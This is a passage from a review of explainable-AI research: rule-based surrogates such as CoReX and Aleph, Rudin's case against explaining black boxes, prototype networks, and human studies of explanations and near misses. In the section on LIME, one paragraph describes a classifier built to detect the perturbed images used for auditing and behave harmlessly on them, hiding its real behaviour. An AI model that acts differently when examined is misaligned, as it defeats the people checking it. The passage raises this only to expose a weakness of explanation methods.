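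Finzel and colleagues conclude that the results strongly support their hypothesis, which is fair for the Picasso faces and partly fair for Adience. But they should also have switched off an equal number of relevant filters that don't appear in the rules. Without that comparison, the drop may show only that relevant filters matter, not that Aleph chose the right ones. Removing filters below the threshold is a weaker comparison because those filters are unimportant and therefore harmless to remove, and in Adience there were only five or eight of them.

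For relations, the test has the same weakness as hiding patches in LIME. Performance would drop as much in a network that depends only on whether two filters respond at all as in one that depends on whether one responds above the other. The group still concludes that the spatial arrangement in the rules contributes to the network's performance. Testing this would require something like the 2019 swapping method. The Picasso networks must respond to arrangement in some way because of how the dataset was built, but this would be true whatever rules Aleph had learned.

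CoReX lets users forbid a relation, but this changes only the rules, not the network. In the group's own example, one rule for the Adience photographs referred to a flaw at the border of an image. When the group prevented Aleph from using this flaw in its rules, Aleph found other rules that covered all the earlier examples except one outlier with the flaw. The group presents this as a way to correct explanations. It also means that at least two different sets of rules fit the same network almost equally well, and fidelity can't show which of them, if either, describes how the network works.

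The rules can still help find unusual images. In one case the network recognised a teapot that the rules did not cover, because the spout filter was not among the most relevant filters for that picture.

### Four bird experts

For the human evaluation, the group trained networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, such as Brewer's and vesper sparrows from fox and song sparrows. Four people with experience in birdwatching, species identification or bird photography ranked four kinds of explanation by usefulness. These were a heatmap highlighting the important areas, a verbal rule, the two combined, and an official description of the species.

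The raters preferred both the combined explanations and the official descriptions to a heatmap or a rule alone. They agreed fairly well about sparrows (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70) but not about blackbirds (0.18), and the overall alpha was 0.44. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. On the scale the group cites, anything below 0.67 is low.

People predictably found the combined explanation more useful, since it contains everything in the other two. The official descriptions also ranked high, although they contain no information about the network. The raters were therefore apparently judging how well an explanation helps to tell the birds apart. Asking them to predict the network's answers or spot its mistakes would instead have tested how well an explanation helps them understand the classifier.

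### Work since CoReX

The University of Bamberg's page on Bettina Finzel lists a preprint of CoReX under another title, *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept*, and a master's thesis from May 2025 that extends CoReX with probabilistic logic. Probabilistic rules might suit categories with unclear boundaries better than Aleph's rules, which either cover an image or don't.

Another follow-up uses concepts without relations. In *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification*, Kaidashova, Finzel and Schmid (2025) compare a picture of a teapot with the picture of a vase whose activations in the network are most similar. The explanation lists the filters that are relevant to only one of the two. Explanations were shortest when limited to the most relevant filters, but the median was still about 17 filters, each of which needs a name before a reader can understand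 the explanation.

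## 2019 to 2026: explain the black box or replace it

A surrogate can match a network's outputs without matching the way it computes them, so some researchers prefer to use a readable model from the start. Rudin (2018) made an influential case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which a journal published in 2019. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is concerned with decisions such as bail, parole and medical diagnosis, where a mistake can ruin someone's life.

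### The argument against surrogates

Rudin argues that if a surrogate reproduced everything the black box computes, people could use the surrogate instead of the black box. If a surrogate doesn't reproduce everything, some of its explanations are wrong. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that users can then trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

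Users can partly guard against this by running both models on the same input and ignoring the explanation when the answers differ. That doesn't help when the two models reach the same answer in different ways, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a program that doesn't take race as an input. Rudin doesn't claim to know how COMPAS works, since its formula is secret, but she argues that the surrogate couldn't show whether COMPAS depends on race. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of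 explanations.

Rudin also shares the complaint of Schmid's Bamberg group about highlighting. In one of her figures, the highlighted evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the evidence that it shows a transverse flute. Schmid's group responded with more expressive explanations, whereas Rudin gave up on explaining black boxes.

Her remedy would be expensive if readable models were much less accurate, but she argues that they often aren't. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules had similar rates of true and false positives. The list predicts an arrest within two years for

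- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences,
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

In her team's project on power failures in New York City, accuracy varied by at most 1% between algorithms. Being able to read the models helped more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that some accurate models will be readable. Many different models often have nearly the same accuracy on a limited dataset, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. She presents this as a conjecture, and her evidence comes mostly from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. Individual pixels have no such meaning, so a short rule about pixels is unlikely to classify photographs accurately. She accepts that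 interpretability is much harder to define for images.

### When LIME contradicts itself

Post-hoc explanations can also change while the network stays the same. *What is Missing in XAI So Far?* (Schmid and Wrede, 2022), a review of explainable AI (XAI), treats such inconsistency as a sign of low fidelity. Its example is LIME, which highlights different parts of an image depending on the algorithm that divides the image into superpixels. The choice of algorithm doesn't affect how the network reached its decision, so it shouldn't affect the explanation. LIME's random sampling also makes its explanations vary.

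In principle, a dishonest developer could also manipulate LIME's explanations. LIME's altered images contain flat patches that ordinary photographs don't, so the developer could build a classifier that detects these images and switches to harmless behaviour. The explanation would then be based on that harmless behaviour.

The Bamberg methods share these weaknesses to different degrees. The goldfish and school bus experiments have all of them because they used LIME's superpixels and random painting-over. LIME-Aleph avoids the segmentation problem by using a fixed grid, but it still relies on LIME to select the parts. Patches of plain background should all have weights near zero, so LIME may choose among them by chance, which affects which swaps Aleph receives. The swapped images look like ordinary pictures of blocks, so a deceptive classifier would be less able to detect them, but it could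 still distort LIME's selection.

The Picasso experiment of 2020 used no attribution method, while SymMetric and CoReX trace the network's activations instead of querying it with altered images. Their results can vary for other reasons, such as CoReX's relevance threshold and random differences between training runs of the 2020 detectors.

### Why the Bamberg group keeps the network

Rabold's dissertation starts from the trade-off that Rudin disputes. Decision trees and ILP produce models that people can read, but Rabold considers their performance on real-world problems "rather poor", mainly because they can't work with raw data. Translating an image into symbols for ILP may also lose important information. Rabold therefore keeps the network to make the decisions and adds a readable surrogate to explain them.

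The claim about raw pixels is sound, but Rabold infers too much from it. It implies only that something like a network has to find the noses and windows. A rule might still be able to make the final decision once the parts have been found, and none of the group's experiments described above measured how much accuracy that would lose. As for explaining the network instead of replacing it, Rabold concedes that every simplification made for the sake of explanation loses some of the network's complexity, and he describes a second trade-off, between fidelity and interpretability.

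Schmid herself is less committed to surrogates. Schmid and Wrede describe readable models both as surrogates for black boxes and as alternatives to them, without ranking the two uses. They insist that an explanation must not mislead people about what information the system used, and find that researchers have done little to measure whether explanations meet this standard.

In their German white paper *Nachvollziehbare KI* ("Comprehensible AI"), Samek and Schmid (2025) come closer to Rudin's position. They advise developers to check first whether a simple readable model would serve the purpose better than a complex black box, and they warn that explanations produced from outside a model aren't always faithful to it. However, people who have to use a commercial system without access to its inner workings can get no other kind of explanation. Rudin proposes laws to change this. One would ban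 black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well, and a weaker one would oblige companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### Readable image classifiers

Rudin's answer for images is a network that classifies them by comparing parts. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, including Rudin, added a "prototype layer" to the end of an ordinary convolutional network. During training, this layer selects prototypes, which are parts of training images that are typical of each class, such as the head of a blue jay. The network also learns how to measure the similarity between two image parts. For a new image, it measures how closely the image's parts resemble the prototypes, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds the results for each class.

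In her example, the network recognises a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat, feathers and belly resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training images. This explanation is part of the calculation that produces the answer, so its fidelity isn't in question in the same way. She reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues had built them from.

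This undermines the general claim that image classifiers have to be black boxes, but two gaps remain. First, many opaque layers compute the similarity measure. A reader learns that the network scored one throat as similar to another, but not whether colour, texture or shape made them similar.

The second gap matters more for the Bamberg group's subject. Like LIME's surrogate, the weighted sum of similarities has no term for where two parts sit relative to each other, so a prototype of a single nose would not help with the Picasso faces. The network would need prototypes large enough to include, for example, a nose with a mouth below it, and a reader would have to guess that the arrangement was what mattered. The prototype network is therefore a good reply to Rabold for classes that differ in their parts, such as bird species, but not yet for classes that differ in how the parts are arranged.

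### Letting the rule decide

A middle course is to use a network to find the parts of an image and a learned rule to classify it. Schmid and Wrede mention that an explanation can sometimes be used in place of the original model to classify new cases, provided it isn't significantly less accurate.

The Picasso experiment comes close to meeting this condition. Even if Aleph's rule was wrong every time it disagreed with VGG16, it classified at least 98.6% of the test faces correctly. Rudin's dilemma therefore fully applies here. The network's early layers are still necessary because the detectors for eyes, noses and mouths take their activations as input, but the later layers, which turn these activations into a decision, could be removed.

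The result would be only partly readable, since nobody can read how a detector recognises a nose. But the rule would be faithful by definition, and people could trace a wrong decision either to a misplaced part or to the rule. However, someone has to know the right concepts in advance and mark them in several hundred images, which is easy for faces with four movable features and much harder for tumours or sparrows.

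CoReX avoids this work by taking its concepts from the network, but its rules can't replace the network in the same way. The network has to produce a class score before CoReX can find the relevant filters and supply the facts that the rules need.

### Do rules help people?

Both sides assume that people understand rules. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a way to test this. He called a machine learning system "weak" if it improves with more data, "strong" if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, and "ultra-strong" if people who learn from it outperform people who studied only the data.

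Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write the effect of an explanation as a difference between two groups:

E = τ_ex − τ_h

Here τ_ex is the average score people get on new problems after studying the machine's explanation, and τ_h is the average score of people who learned from examples alone. A system can count as ultra-strong only if E is positive and a statistical test supports the difference.

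In 2018, Stephen Muggleton, Schmid and others were the first to demonstrate such an effect, using rules learned by ILP as explanations. According to Rabold and colleagues, the rules met Michie's criterion both for family relations and for an invented chemistry domain with the same logical structure. The invented domain is a useful control because participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about families.

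An explanation can also make E negative. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), by Lun Ai, Muggleton, Schmid and others, examined this in simple games. It defines an explanation as harmful if people perform worse with it. The hypothesis was that harm occurs when rules are complex and hard to carry out in one's head. Summarizing this work and a later study on sorting, Ai and colleagues report that explanations become counterproductive when understanding them takes more effort than solving the problem unaided. By this standard, CoReX's rules for Picasso faces, which contain 44 filters, would be a poor explanation even if they described the network perfectly.

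The 2025 study tested whether language models could write the explanations. Participants saw an electrical circuit with one faulty gate and chose the first test for finding it. The best test splits the possible faults into equal halves. With ten possible faults, a five-to-five split yields one bit of information and a one-to-nine split yields 0.47 bits. Each choice was scored from 0, for a test that yields no information, to 1, for the best test available.

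An ILP system learned a strategy for choosing tests, and language models translated its programs into plain English. Other language models rated the results, and human experts chose the final texts from the top-rated quarter. The experts were needed because some highly rated explanations had a critical error: they didn't account for how the circuit was connected.

Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people and analysed the results of 144. Of these, 40 learned without explanations, 62 received explanations from the language models, and 42 received short ones written by experts. Each person then solved 15 problems, five each about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The type of explanation made no significant difference in any of the three areas (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

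A further analysis covered the 56 participants who did best on their first problem. On the circuits, those with expert explanations outperformed those without any by about one standard deviation, while the language models' explanations gave no advantage. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers found it by dividing the participants in several ways after the planned analysis had failed, and each condition had only about 20 people in this subgroup. The expert group also saw highlights in the feedback that the group without explanations didn't get. The group with the language models' texts saw them too, so the highlights can't explain why the experts' texts did better than the models'. Ai and colleagues suspect that length made the difference, because the experts kept to the central decision rule and the language models wrote more. The judging models had preferred the longer texts,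 so their ratings didn't predict what people would learn.

### Near misses

An explanation can also contrast a member of a category with something that narrowly fails to belong to it. Patrick Winston used such "near misses" in 1970 to teach a computer what an arch is. Two pillars under a roof that touch each other are a near miss for an arch, while a tower of blocks is a far miss. The idea fits psychological findings that people learn more about a light bulb by comparing it with a candle than with a cat.

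Rabold and colleagues developed GENME, an algorithm that finds near misses for a rule learned by ILP. For the fact that Ian is Kate's grandfather, it works as follows:

1. Take the grandfather rule with the names Ian, Tom and Kate filled in.
2. Replace a condition with its opposite, using a list of opposites supplied by the user. "Male" becomes "female", for example.
3. Search the known facts for people who satisfy the changed rule but not the original one.
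4. Rank the results by how many of the names have changed.

The closest result is Jodie, Kate's grandmother. Only one name changes, because Jodie is also a parent of Tom. Replacing "parent" with "child" gives Mat, Ian's grandson, and changes two names. GENME uses only people who appear in the facts, whereas a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan with a higher income", may describe a case that doesn't exist.

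In the family tree, GENME accepted eight of 96 possible pairs as near misses. In another test, on computer files that a user might want to delete, it accepted 68 of 80. The selection therefore depends mostly on the ranking, and the ranking measures distance in a slightly odd way. Lynn is Mat's grandmother in exactly the same sense that Jodie is Kate's, but GENME ranks Lynn and Mat as far as possible from Jodie and Kate because all three names are different.

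The group ran an online study with 73 participants to find out whether people like such explanations. It compared a general rule, an example, a near miss and a far miss for the concepts "grandfather" and "arch". In one part, participants rated from 1 to 5 how helpful each explanation was for three purposes. Rabold's dissertation gives the average ratings for both concepts.

| Concept and purpose | Rule | Example | Near miss | Far miss |
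|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather: general concept | 4.97 | 4.52 | 2.93 | 2.19 |
| Grandfather: a particular case | 4.14 | 4.70 | 2.49 | 2.37 |
| Grandfather: what the concept excludes | 2.95 | 2.62 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| Arch: general concept | 4.45 | 4.70 | 2.70 | 2.36 |
| Arch: a particular case | 4.56 | 4.27 | 2.74 | 2.38 |
| Arch: what the concept excludes | 3.25 | 2.73 | 3.95 | 3.82 |

Near misses scored highest for showing what a concept excludes, but far misses also scored higher than rules on this measure. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from seeing any negative example. For arches, near misses scored only 0.13 points higher than far misses.

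Participants also chose between pairs of explanations. The group had expected a rule with a near miss to work especially well, but it was not the top choice for either concept. For grandfathers, participants preferred a rule with an example, which they chose in about 96% of its comparisons, against 63% for a rule with a near miss. For arches, where the examples were drawings, they preferred an example with a near miss, at about 81%, and chose a rule with a near miss in only about 42%.

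These are opinions about helpfulness from participants who already knew what a grandfather is and had to imagine explaining it to a friend from another culture. Schmid and Wrede point out that people often fail to notice when they haven't understood an explanation. A test like Michie's, in which people sort new cases after seeing a near miss, would be stronger evidence.

### When the rule needs explaining

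The low ratings of rules as explanations of exclusion still point to a difficulty for both sides of the dispute. A rule lists what is sufficient for membership, and readers have to work out for themselves what it rules out. Even AlexNet's short rule for the Picasso faces could mislead readers because it uses "left of". Samek and Schmid make the same point about readable models in general, noting that decision trees and regressions with many variables are hard to interpret. Replacing a black box with rules would remove the doubt about fidelity, but people might still need examples and near misses to understand the rules.

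When the rule is a surrogate for a network, a near miss needs an extra check, because GENME confirms only that the rule excludes the case and the network might still accept it. Someone explaining an image classifier would have to run the network on the near miss too, as LIME-Aleph does with its swapped images. If the network accepts a face that the rule excludes, the explanation contains an error.
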